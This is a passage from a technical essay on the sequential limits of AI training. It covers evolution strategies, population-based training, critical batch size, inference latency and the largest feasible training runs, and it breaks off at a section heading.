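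Under the low-dimension explanation, only a few directions are useful, but the noise in the updates still fills the whole space, as it would if every parameter mattered. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* reports that the model moves 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the direction of improvement. The earlier error formula gives almost the same ratio, since for 7 billion parameters and 30 candidates the error is about 15,300 times as long as the gradient.

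What makes the problem easy must be that most of this movement does little harm. The settings of Qiu and colleagues show how small it is for each parameter. If α is the step size and T the number of generations, random errors move a typical parameter by

α√(T/λ)

over the whole run. With α = 0.0005, T = 500 and λ = 30, this is 0.002. Every candidate already carries random noise of 0.001 per parameter, and the candidates work well enough for their scores to guide the search. By the end of the run, the model has wandered only about twice as far as a single perturbation. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* cites measurements by Hoy and colleagues in which the total movement matched this random-walk prediction to within a few percent.

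Random errors also partly cancel over many generations. If the direction of improvement stayed the same for 500 generations, the ratio of noise to progress would fall from 15,300 to about 680. The remaining noise would still ruin a model that was sensitive to changes in every direction. The effective dimension defined earlier accounts for differences in sensitivity by giving little weight to flat directions, where changes barely affect performance.

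This makes a low effective dimension the most plausible explanation, but the leveling-off at 30 candidates does not measure it directly. With a fixed step size, the gain per update approaches a ceiling once the harm from noise is small. A larger population could then allow longer steps, but an experiment with a fixed step size would miss that benefit. Noise in the scores also complicates the measurement. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that when candidates write new answers for each evaluation, subtracting the scores of two opposite perturbations does not reliably cancel the noise. A direct test would measure the curvature and the noise during training, which *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* leaves to future work.

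If the explanation is right, fine-tuning takes little computation, but there is also a limit to how much more hardware can help. Once a few dozen candidates capture most of the possible gain per generation, a thousand processors can test each candidate on more questions or run larger models, but most of the 500 generations are still needed. Training from scratch seems to be different. For the small language model with 4.9 million parameters, a million evaluations covered 524,288 directions. If all directions had mattered equally, those evaluations would have given only about a tenth of the gain from an exact gradient, and larger populations could have helped further.

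### Evolution on a wafer-sized chip

Most of these experiments ran for no more than a few thousand generations, because each evaluation involved playing a game or answering questions. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (Moreno, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how fast generations can pass when evaluation takes almost no time. It used the Cerebras CS-2, a computer with a single chip the size of a dinner plate that holds 850,000 small processors. Each processor has its own memory and exchanges data directly with its neighbors.

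The program runs an island model, with one island of 32 agents on each processor. To fill each place in an island's next generation, the program picks five agents at random, copies the fittest and then applies mutations. Neighboring processors exchange agents in the background without waiting for one another. On 562,500 processors, the islands completed 17,688 generations a second, so each generation took about 57 microseconds. At 32 agents per processor, the total population was 18 million, although the paper's abstract gives 16 million.

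A run of a million generations therefore included about 18 trillion evaluations in under a minute, but the agents were extremely simple. Each agent was 128 bits of data, including a single number for its fitness. Mutation changed that number directly, and evaluation consisted of reading it. In tests on a simulated version of the chip, recording ancestry took up about half of the running time, and the rate rose from 24,138 to 47,175 generations a second without it.

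These runs measured only throughput. With 1,600 processors, the chip completed 17,734 generations a second, almost the same rate as with 350 times as many processors. Every run lasted a million generations regardless of population size, and the researchers aimed to reconstruct family trees, not to solve a problem. The population was also not well mixed, because the processors were arranged in a 750 by 750 square and a successful agent's descendants could spread by roughly one processor per generation. They would take about 1,500 generations, or a twelfth of a second, to cross from one corner to the opposite one.

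For comparison, Moreno and colleagues cite Avida, an older system whose organisms are small self-copying programs. It runs about 20,000 generations a day with 10,000 organisms on one processor. The wafer's rate would give 1.5 billion generations a day, but an agent that had to run a program or control a body would take much longer to evaluate.

### Programs that a language model improves

Better mutations can also reduce the number of generations needed. In program search, the candidates are computer programs, and a language model writes the changes. The system keeps a collection of programs with their scores, shows the model a few of the better ones, and asks for an improvement. It then runs the new program and stores it with its score. A random change to a program usually breaks it, while a language model can propose a sensible change to many lines at once.

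The number of candidate programs needed has fallen quickly. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, introduced in 2023, typically generated on the order of a million programs per problem. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses stronger models and needs thousands. Later in 2025, Sakana AI reported that ShinkaEvolve had found a record-setting way to pack 26 circles into a square after about 150 programs. A run of 150 programs cannot contain more than 150 successive improvements, so informed mutations reduce depth as well as total work.

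AlphaEvolve's language models and evaluators work continuously rather than in rounds with a fixed number of candidates, and each new program draws on the programs in the collection at that moment. This keeps the hardware busy, but each program still needs a score before others can build on it. According to DeepMind's paper, an evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing. Unless many machines share that work, new generations appear slowly and the system can make few successive improvements.

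The same paper includes a test of breadth against depth. In one version of the system, the language model always received the original program instead of an improved one, so all its proposals were first-generation mutants. This version did worse than the full system on both test problems: finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and arranging spheres so that as many as possible touch a central one. Building on earlier results therefore helped even when a language model made the mutations.

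A 2026 successor, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* by Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues, compares many rounds with a single round of the same total number of attempts. On problems in mathematics and programming, 50 rounds of 512 attempts gave better solutions than the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same starting model. Not all of the benefit came from building on earlier programs, because the method also trained the language model after each round.

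## Training a population of neural networks

Population-based training (PBT) copies good networks and alters their training settings, and every network in the population also learns by gradient descent. Each gradient step uses a batch of examples to adjust the network's parameters, and the next step starts from the adjusted parameters. A run of 100,000 steps therefore requires at least 100,000 computations in sequence.

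Processors can work on the examples in a batch at the same time. Like a larger population in an evolution strategy, a larger batch reduces the number of steps up to a point, but as the batch grows, training eventually requires much more data.

### The critical batch size

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a formula for this trade-off:

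(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

Here S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a chosen level of performance, and E is the number of examples it processes in those steps. For language models, E usually counts tokens. S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, which a run approaches as its batches grow without limit. E_min is the smallest possible number of examples, which a run approaches as its batches shrink. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min.

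With a constant batch size B, E equals B × S, and the formula becomes

S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B) and E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit).

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps (S_min) and uses twice the minimum data (E_min). The table is based on an assumed S_min of 100,000 steps and E_min of 10¹² tokens, so the critical batch size is 10 million tokens.

| Tokens per step | Steps | Total tokens |
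|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,100,000 | 1.1 trillion |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 2 trillion |
| 100 million | 110,000 | 11 trillion |
| 1 billion | 101,000 | 101 trillion |

Raising the batch size from 10 million to 100 million tokens requires 5.5 times as much data and cuts the number of training steps by a factor of 1.8. Raising it tenfold again, to 1 billion tokens, multiplies the data by nine and cuts the number of steps by only a further 8%.

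The formula comes from an analysis of a single step. The gradient of a batch equals the true gradient G plus random noise, because the batch is only a sample of the data. If Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples, the noise in a batch of B examples has covariance Σ/B. With H as the matrix of curvatures, a step of size ε reduces the error on average by

ε|G|² − ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

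Noise makes long steps risky, so the best ε is smaller for small batches. At the best ε, the step achieves a fraction

B/(B + B_noise), where B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG),

of the improvement that the exact gradient would give. This has the same form as the earlier result for evolution strategies, with B_noise in place of the number of parameters plus one. If B_noise stayed constant, a run would need 1 + B_noise/B times the minimum number of steps, which is the formula above with B_crit = B_noise.

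The formula closely fitted most of the full training runs that McCandlish and colleagues tested, even though B_noise changes during training and the analysis assumes that the best next step is also the best for the whole run. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations, for five-a-side games of Dota 2. The Dota figure is a lower bound because testing larger batches would have cost too much. Within a single run, the critical batch size typically rose at least tenfold, because the gradient shrinks as the error falls while the noise stays roughly the same.

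At about the same time, Shallue and colleagues trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, dataset and training algorithm. They tuned the training settings separately for each batch size, which many earlier studies had not done. In every combination, increasing the batch size at first reduced the number of training steps proportionally, then by less, and eventually not at all. The largest useful batch size varied greatly between combinations. Adding momentum increased it, but making a network wider did not always increase it, and it had no consistent relationship with the size of the dataset.

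### Longer training allows larger batches

Later experiments with language models did find that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each took to reach a target error. When the training data grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47 power of the number of parameters, or about 3.5 times from the smallest model to the largest. When every model trained toward an error that took about 3.1 billion tokens to reach, the exponent was only 0.087, or about 1.3 times over the same range. Training a single model size on more data raised the critical batch size about as much as increasing data and model size together.

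The finding may not contradict the earlier result. A language model usually sees each piece of text once, so more data means a longer run that reaches a lower error. The networks in Shallue and colleagues' experiments could go through a small dataset many times.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest why model size matters so little. As networks of a suitable design become wider, their errors follow nearly the same course during training. Beyond a certain width, changing the batch size should therefore affect them all in nearly the same way.

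In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different network design and training settings. They found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data and does not depend on model size. The minimum number of steps, S_min, equals E_min divided by the critical batch size, so it also grows as the square root of the data. A hundred times more data allows batches ten times larger but still requires at least ten times as many steps.

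The minimum number of steps grows even more slowly relative to total work. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and reaching a given error with the least computation requires increasing parameters and data together. Total work then grows as the square of the data, and the minimum number of steps grows as the fourth root of total work. If the pattern continued, 10,000 times more FLOP would require only about ten times as many steps, though each step may take longer in a larger model.

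Zhang and colleagues define the critical batch size as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. McCandlish and colleagues allow twice as many steps as perfect scaling would predict, so their definition gives a value roughly five times higher for the same run. Bergsma and colleagues restate the Zhang group's result for a model with 302 million parameters as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For a run of a trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 10 million tokens. The experiments behind the formula stopped at around 25 billion training tokens, so this figure relies on a fortyfold extrapolation.

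Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during training. They started several short runs with different batch sizes from saved copies of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo language models, taken at different points in training. Each run used 2 billion tokens, and they took the critical batch size at each point to be the largest that did not noticeably raise the error. It was near zero at the start, rose quickly, and leveled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for both models.

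Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a batch size that doubled twice during training. The model reached a slightly lower error than in the original run, with 43% fewer steps. They could not say whether the leveling-off of the critical batch size fits the square-root law, which describes whole runs of different lengths. If the critical batch size did stop rising, the number of steps in very long runs would grow in proportion to the data.

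They also found that the simplified noise measurement recommended by McCandlish and colleagues gave values several orders of magnitude too low. That measurement assumes equal curvature in all directions and plain gradient descent, whereas language models are usually trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The diminishing returns also appear in direct measurements, so the evidence for them does not depend on this method of prediction.

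The exact formula fits some modern training schedules poorly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied schedules that keep the step size constant for most of the run and reduce it only at the end. During the constant phase, small batches needed less data to reach a moderate error but more data to reach a low one. Under the original formula, smaller batches should always need less data. Zhou and colleagues fitted a replacement with a best batch size, which rises as the error falls, and a smallest batch size that can reach a given error. The replacement still has a minimum number of steps, and the data required grows without limit as a run approaches that minimum. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise proposes a formula in which very small batches waste data and very large ones bring diminishing returns.

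Some runs are still far from the limit. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens gave almost the same final error after training on 10.4 billion tokens. The largest batch cut the number of steps from about 40,000 to 5,000 and raised the error by at most 0.004.

### Batches in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, so its training data changes as it improves. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) cites studies in which increasing the batch size beyond a threshold brought little benefit or even hurt performance. It proposes starting with small batches and enlarging them once the model's behavior is more stable. For methods that train a network to predict future rewards, *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025)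 found little correlation between the best batch size and a critical batch size estimated from gradient noise.

Language models that already have strong skills can use large batches well. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on two years of the AIME contest. The table shows how many updates each run took to reach a score of about 77% on the same hardware.

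| Answers per update | Updates | Total answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Up to a batch size of 8,192 answers, increasing the batch reduced the number of updates almost in proportion. Beyond that size, the model needed 1.6 times as many answers in total. The first four totals are exactly equal partly because the researchers tested the model only at intervals. The number of updates had not reached a clear minimum even at the largest batch, so more hardware could have shortened this kind of training considerably. But each update also involves answers of up to about 16,000 tokens, which the model writes one token at a time.

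The savings depended on raising the step size along with the batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 answers without raising the step size, the run still needed 100 updates and took longer than with the smaller batch.

### How PBT works

Before training a network, someone must choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the batch size and the step size, or learning rate. A poor choice can ruin a run. A common way to choose them is to train many networks in parallel with different settings and keep the best. This takes only as long as one run, but no network benefits from the others' results. Another way is to finish a run, adjust the settings and start again, which usually finds better settings but takes many successive runs.

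PBT combines the two. The version that Jaderberg and colleagues used in several experiments works as follows:

1. Create a population of networks, each with random parameters and its own hyperparameters.
2. Train each network by gradient descent for a set period.
3. Score the network on the quantity that matters, which can differ from the error that gradient descent reduces.
4. If it ranks in the bottom 20%, replace its parameters and hyperparameters with those of a random network in the top 20%.
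5. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and return to step 2.

Each network goes through this loop at its own pace. In a variant for translation models, a network copied another only if a statistical test showed the other was better. That experiment trained 32 networks for 400,000 steps each and compared them every 2,000 steps, so there were about 200 opportunities for selection in the time of one run.

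A small example shows what copying adds. Two learners each try to bring two numbers from 0.9 to zero, and their score is 1.2 minus the sum of the numbers' squares. Neither can see this formula, and each has settings that let it reduce only one number. Left alone, each ends with a score of about 0.4. When the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its settings, they reach the maximum of 1.2. One line of descent can therefore use several settings in turn, including settings that would fail if a network kept them for the whole run.

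The same happened with real networks. On a set of three-dimensional games, PBT with 40 networks raised the average score to 106% of human performance, from 93% with 40 independently trained networks. On four Atari games, the average rose from 147% to 181% of human performance. The translation models slightly outperformed a version that experts had tuned extensively by hand. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained networks on the three-dimensional games using PBT's final hyperparameters from the start. These networks did worse than those trained with PBT, so changing the hyperparameters during training helped.

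PBT can greatly shorten the search for good settings. If one run takes two weeks and a team would otherwise do ten runs in succession, PBT cuts the search from 20 weeks to two. A larger population does not shorten those two weeks, because the weights of every surviving network still result from a full sequence of gradient steps. Better settings can indirectly save time by letting a network reach a particular score sooner, but only up to a limit.

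Much of the computation does not contribute directly to the final network's parameters. The 32 translation models together took 12.8 million gradient steps, but only 400,000 of them, or about 3%, are in the winner's line of descent. The other steps helped only by showing which networks to copy. If the same processors had been used to enlarge the batch of a single network, every gradient would have contributed to its parameters. This would speed up training more than PBT while the batch is well below the critical size. Above that size, extra processors may be more useful in PBT.

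On Atari, populations of 10 networks or fewer gave erratic and often poor results. Populations of 20 to 40 gave consistent improvements, and larger ones brought diminishing returns.

A population can be trained with fewer processors than it has members, although the run takes longer. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) divided training into many short trials, each of which continues from saved parameters. A cluster can run these trials whenever it has room and can replace a machine that fails.

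### The cost of judging too early

PBT selects networks for their current scores, which can favor settings that do harm later. Lowering the learning rate is a common example. A high rate makes the parameters jump around a good solution, so lowering it often improves a network's score at once, but the network then learns more slowly. If PBT compares networks soon after such a change, the low rate spreads through the population, and the run may end with a worse network than a schedule that kept the rate high for longer would have produced.

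Waiting longer between comparisons makes the scores more informative but leaves fewer rounds of selection. In a run of 400,000 steps, comparing the networks every 2,000 steps allows 200 rounds, while comparing them every 50,000 steps allows eight. A larger population does not remove this trade-off, though it can keep some networks that look poor at first.

Valentin Dalibard and Max Jaderberg proposed a remedy called FIRE PBT in 2021. It assumes that if two networks have similar scores and train with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better. Part of the population still competes on current scores, while other members compete on how fast they improve under similar hyperparameters. On the ImageNet image-recognition task, FIRE PBT outperformed the original algorithm and matched a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule.

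In 2025, Waël Doulazmi and colleagues divided the population into groups and compared the networks in each group at a different interval. Short intervals allow quick adaptation, while long ones protect networks that need more time to improve. Good networks can move between groups, under rules that stop those from the fast groups from taking over the population. On simulated robot tasks, this improved long-term performance, while ordinary PBT could eventually fall behind a simple random search.

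The same year, Alexander Chebykin, Tanja Alderliesten and Peter Bosman proposed a different algorithm, which restarts the search with different intervals and reuses the parameters learned so far, so users don't have to guess a good interval in advance. On average over eight tasks, it did at least as well as five earlier versions of PBT.

### Leagues of competing agents

When the members of a population play against one another, a network's score depends on how good its opponents are. A tactic that wins early in training may fail once the others have learned to counter it, and a network cannot practice against a tactic until an opponent has discovered it. This creates a chain of dependence in addition to the one between gradient steps.

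In 2019, Jaderberg and another group at DeepMind published results for 30 agents trained together to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III. PBT adjusted both the agents' hyperparameters and the internal rewards from which they learned. Each agent played about 450,000 five-minute games. Played one after another in real time, these would have taken more than four years, but the system ran thousands of games at once. Running games in parallel let the agents gain experience quickly, but they still had to improve in response to one another.

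AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a more structured population called a league. In the final version, published in 2019 by Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, 12 agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, learned to beat the whole league. The other nine, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in either the main agents or the whole league. The system periodically stored a frozen copy of an agent as a permanent opponent, so that later agents would not forget how to beat old strategies.

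The league accumulated almost 900 players in this way, about 75 per agent, or a new copy of each agent roughly every 14 hours. About 16,000 matches ran in parallel for each agent, so gathering games was not the main sequential limit. Agents still had to learn in sequence, because an exploiter could attack a new strategy only after a main agent had learned it, and the main agent could fix the weakness only after the exploiter had found it.

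A larger league might have found several weaknesses at once and needed fewer of these rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, a league of three players could contain every pure strategy from the start and would need no rounds of discovery. StarCraft has far too many strategies for that, and many become relevant only after players have learned others. The published experiments did not vary the league's size while keeping everything else the same, so it is unclear how many fewer rounds a larger league would have needed.

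### Merging the experience of many copies

When PBT copies one network over another, the overwritten network's experience is lost. If copies could pool everything they learn, a population could gain years of experience in a much shorter time. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, discussed this possibility in 2021.

The discussion began with Byrnes's essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). Byrnes supposed that researchers discover the human brain's learning algorithm, that it differs fundamentally from current neural networks, and that it needs about 30 years of experience to produce transformative AI. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 30 years of brain activity takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Byrnes noted that AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP in 14 days, so training with ten times as much computation might take 140 days at the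 same rate. Using the 44 days of AlphaStar's final league instead of 14 gives 440 days. Both estimates depend on a brain-like algorithm running in parallel as well as AlphaStar did.

Branwen objected that the speed of a single copy matters little if many copies can learn at once. DeepMind's AlphaZero took about 0.05 seconds per turn, yet it trained in hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played simultaneously. Language models and Dota agents already learned from batches of millions of tokens or observations. Branwen expected general AI to benefit from even larger batches, since it would have to learn many difficult tasks.

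He also cited an experiment by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, in which an image classifier needed 3,000 steps when each step used the full dataset of 50,000 images, compared with 117,000 steps with batches of 128. Using the full dataset reduced depth 39-fold but processed about ten times as many images in total.

Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. Ten copies of a model with the abilities of an eight-year-old each spend an hour on a different activity, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking program or building a virtual sandcastle. He asked whether one model could then acquire everything the ten had learned, and be no worse than if it had done all ten activities in sequence. He imagined that a machine-learning engineer would say yes and a biologist would say no. He took a position in between. He thought copies could probably pool unrelated experiences if they merged often enough,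 but that some learning builds on earlier learning, since people learn multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before advanced algebra.

The imagined biologist's answer did not persuade Branwen. He argued that animals cannot split into copies and merge again, so their learning in sequence does not show that their learning algorithms require it. He also argued that an agent with several hypotheses gains by testing them all at once, even if the copies can only report what they observed. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would help but did not know whether it could cut 30 years of sequential experience to 15, five or two. He added the possibility to his essay as a reason training might be faster than his cautious estimate.

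Branwen's examples are strong evidence that current networks can learn from many experiences at once. Even cutting 30 years to two would require combining only 15 streams of experience, far fewer than the number of text sequences in a typical large batch. But in ordinary batch training, all the copies start each step with the same parameters, and the system combines their gradients before the next step. In Byrnes's example, each copy learns separately for an hour before the merger, and the resulting changes may conflict.

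A 2023 experiment by Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes closer to this case. Their method, DiLoCo, trains eight copies of a language model separately for 500 steps, combines their changes into one model, and repeats. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. One copy trained alone reached 16.23, and the eight merged copies reached 15.02 after the same number of successive steps. A single copy that took eight times as many steps reached 14.72. Merging thus gave about 80% of the improvement from the longer run in about an eighth of the time, ignoring communication delays.

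This result supports Branwen's view for one kind of network, but it does not test subjects that build on one another. A copy that starts on exponentiation before any copy has learned multiplication may learn little worth sharing. Neither writer estimated how much of a 30-year education depends on earlier learning in this way, and there was no brain-like algorithm to test it on.

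## How quickly one step can be run

A run with many sequential steps can still finish quickly if each step is short, which means a small t (the time one evaluation takes) in the earlier formula for wall-clock time. For a neural network that acts in an environment, t includes the time spent on arithmetic in successive layers, reading parameters from memory, passing results between chips and simulating the environment. If selection has to wait for all the scores, t for the whole generation is the time the slowest candidate takes.

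### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one task takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of tasks completed per second. High throughput allows a larger population, but each generation still takes at least as long as the latency of one evaluation.

The average time per evaluation can be much shorter than the time a batch takes. In Lim and colleagues' robot experiments, the graphics processor ran 65,536 evaluations at a time. Each batch took about 2.1 seconds, an average of 32 microseconds per evaluation.

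Simulators that run many copies of an environment at once gain most of their speed from the number of copies. Suppose each step covers a hundredth of a second of simulated time and takes a tenth of a millisecond to compute. The simulator then runs 100 times faster than real time, so a simulated year takes 3.65 days. Ten thousand copies running in parallel produce 10,000 years of experience in the same time, but no copy finishes its year any sooner.

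*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives figures for a language model with 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes. An A100 graphics processor must read all the parameters from memory to write one token. This takes about 7 milliseconds, so it can write about 145 tokens a second of a single text. It has enough arithmetic capacity for around 10,000 tokens a second. Working on many texts at once brings it closer to that figure, because it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, but this doesn't finish any single text faster.

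### The time of one forward pass

A forward pass is one computation through all the layers of a network, which must run in order. A language model normally needs one pass for each token it writes. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that an A100's clock ticks more than a billion times a second, but the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication and about 100 microseconds for one that uses the hardware efficiently. At the efficient speed, a model with 100 layers and two successive multiplications per layer would take 20 milliseconds per pass, or 50 tokens a second. If efficiency doesn't matter, the same 200 multiplications could take as little as 0.9 milliseconds.

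Splitting a model across several chips shortens the time for reading parameters, since each chip reads only its own share. But the chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia, calculated the time per token as

T = max(T_compute, T_memory) + T_exposed,

where T_exposed is mainly the time that chips spend waiting for one another's results. The table gives their estimates for Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on chips similar to Nvidia's Blackwell.

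| Chips | Tokens per second, one text at top speed | Tokens per second, many texts in total | Tokens per second for each of the many texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86 | 17,000 | 43 |
| 32 | 290 | 84,000 | 31 |
| 128 | 776 | 337,000 | 28 |

With sixteen times as many chips, the model generates a single text only nine times faster, because the chips must also exchange data. On 128 chips, reading the parameters takes about 0.7 milliseconds per token. The model has 126 layers with three exchanges each, and at 1.5 microseconds per exchange, these add nearly 0.6 milliseconds. Even infinitely fast memory would only slightly more than double the speed, because it would not shorten the exchanges.

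Davies and colleagues estimate that new kinds of memory could bring large models to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens a second. Going beyond 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or a way to write several tokens in parallel. Speculative decoding is one existing way to write tokens in parallel. A small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. According to the research institute Epoch AI, this can double the speed of a large model without making it worse or more expensive to run.

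Real systems now run much faster than 50 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report up to 500 tokens a second for one user of a 744-billion-parameter model on a single server. The software combines the whole computation into one program, which avoids the delay of starting each operation separately.

Further gains from hardware may come slowly. SemiAnalysis estimates that memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second, grows two to three times with each generation of graphics processors. Memory latency, the delay before the first data arrive, has not improved. Epoch AI calculated that the top speed of a standard model grows only as the cube root of memory bandwidth, because delays in the network between chips become the bottleneck. At these rates, a new generation of chips would let a model generate a single text only about 26% to 44% faster.

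Throughput grows much faster than the speed of a single step. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. In population-based training, hardware progress of this kind increases the population size that can be run much more than the number of generations that fit into a year.

### Limits on the size of a training run

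Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate the gradient. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) asked how much computation a single training run can use if it must finish within three months. Developers can divide the work by giving different chips different examples from the batch, different layers, or different parts of each weight matrix. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, which can also go on separate chips.

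All these methods give each chip a smaller piece of the work, and smaller pieces need more communication per operation. We can picture a matrix multiplication as a block whose three side lengths are the dimensions of the matrices. The arithmetic is proportional to the block's volume, and the data moved in and out is proportional to its surface area. If eight chips share the block by halving each side, each chip does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, which is twice as much data per operation.

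An H100 that reads from its own memory spends more time moving data than calculating when the sides of the block fall below about 900. Connections between servers are much slower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the share of a weight matrix held by each server of eight H100s should therefore be at least 26,000 by 26,000.

In their simulations of H100 clusters, serious losses begin at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where each chip does less than 80% of what it could do alone. Beyond that point, each added chip helps less. In a typical case, eight times as many chips give only four times the speed.

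Latency sets a stricter limit, which no number of chips can overcome. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive it for a network of 100 blocks, each with two successive matrix multiplications:

1. The forward and backward passes together need 400 multiplications in sequence. At 9 microseconds each, including communication, a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
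3. With 4 million tokens per step, the network can process at most 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. By a common rule, the best use of computation is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run uses about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The limit grows with the square of the number of tokens that fit into the run, because a run with more tokens can also train a larger model. Cutting all delays to a tenth would therefore raise the limit a hundredfold, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that technology like today's can do better. Training for nine months instead of three would raise it ninefold. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than nine months make little economic sense, and that the largest runs will reach that length by around 2027.

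Larger batches could raise the limit much further. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of total work. If it grows as the cube root, serious losses begin at 3 × 10³³ FLOP rather than 2 × 10²⁸. Later experiments by Zhang, Bergsma and their colleagues imply that it grows roughly as the fourth root. If that pattern continues in much larger runs, 2 × 10³¹ FLOP is probably too low for an absolute limit.

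Training runs were still well below these levels in 2026. In September of that year, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimated that training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If the largest run grew at that rate from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, it would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027 and 2 × 10³¹ in early 2032. Developers could run out of money before then, since even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

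In PBT and evolution strategies, the members of a population exchange so little data that each can run on a group of chips small enough to communicate efficiently. But every member must still run its own layers in order.

### Episodes that last for years

An evaluation takes much longer if the model has to act for a long time before anyone can score it. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster. It defines the "effective horizon length" as roughly the amount of experience needed to tell which of two similar models is better. Cotra measured this in subjective time, where a subjective second is what a model experiences in one second when it runs at about human speed. She considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

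Her argument that a step could require years of experience starts from the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Natural selection probably improved this ability over many generations, each lasting months or years. Finding out which of two models learns better might also take months or years of experience. One way to train this ability would be to place a population of agents in rich simulated worlds, where they compete and cooperate for several subjective years per episode.

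Cotra estimated that a model running at human speed would make between 0.1 and 10 forward passes a second. In a footnote, she added that training with very long horizons would probably need thousands of passes a second, because otherwise it would take too much wall-clock time. People could not keep up with agents running that fast, so human interaction could provide only a tiny part of the training data.

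The table assumes one forward pass per subjective second and a simulated world that keeps up.

| Forward passes per second | Time for one subjective year | Successive one-year episodes in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3 days | 37 |
| 500 | 17.5 hours | 375 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 hours | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 7,500 |

The fastest speed reported by SemiAnalysis, 500 tokens a second, corresponds at best to the second row. If agents need ten passes per subjective second to react as fast as people, each episode takes ten times as long. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model is about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 400 times as many as the model SemiAnalysis tested. Epoch AI found that top speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. On similar hardware, the larger model might therefore manage only 25 tokens a second, and fewer than 20 successive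 one-year episodes would fit in nine months.

Long episodes may not be necessary, however. Cotra suggests that people could reward behavior they expect to bring good results later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. Models could also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long plans. OpenAI's Dota program learned to win games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast tactical play made up for weaker strategy.

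### Attempts that last for hours

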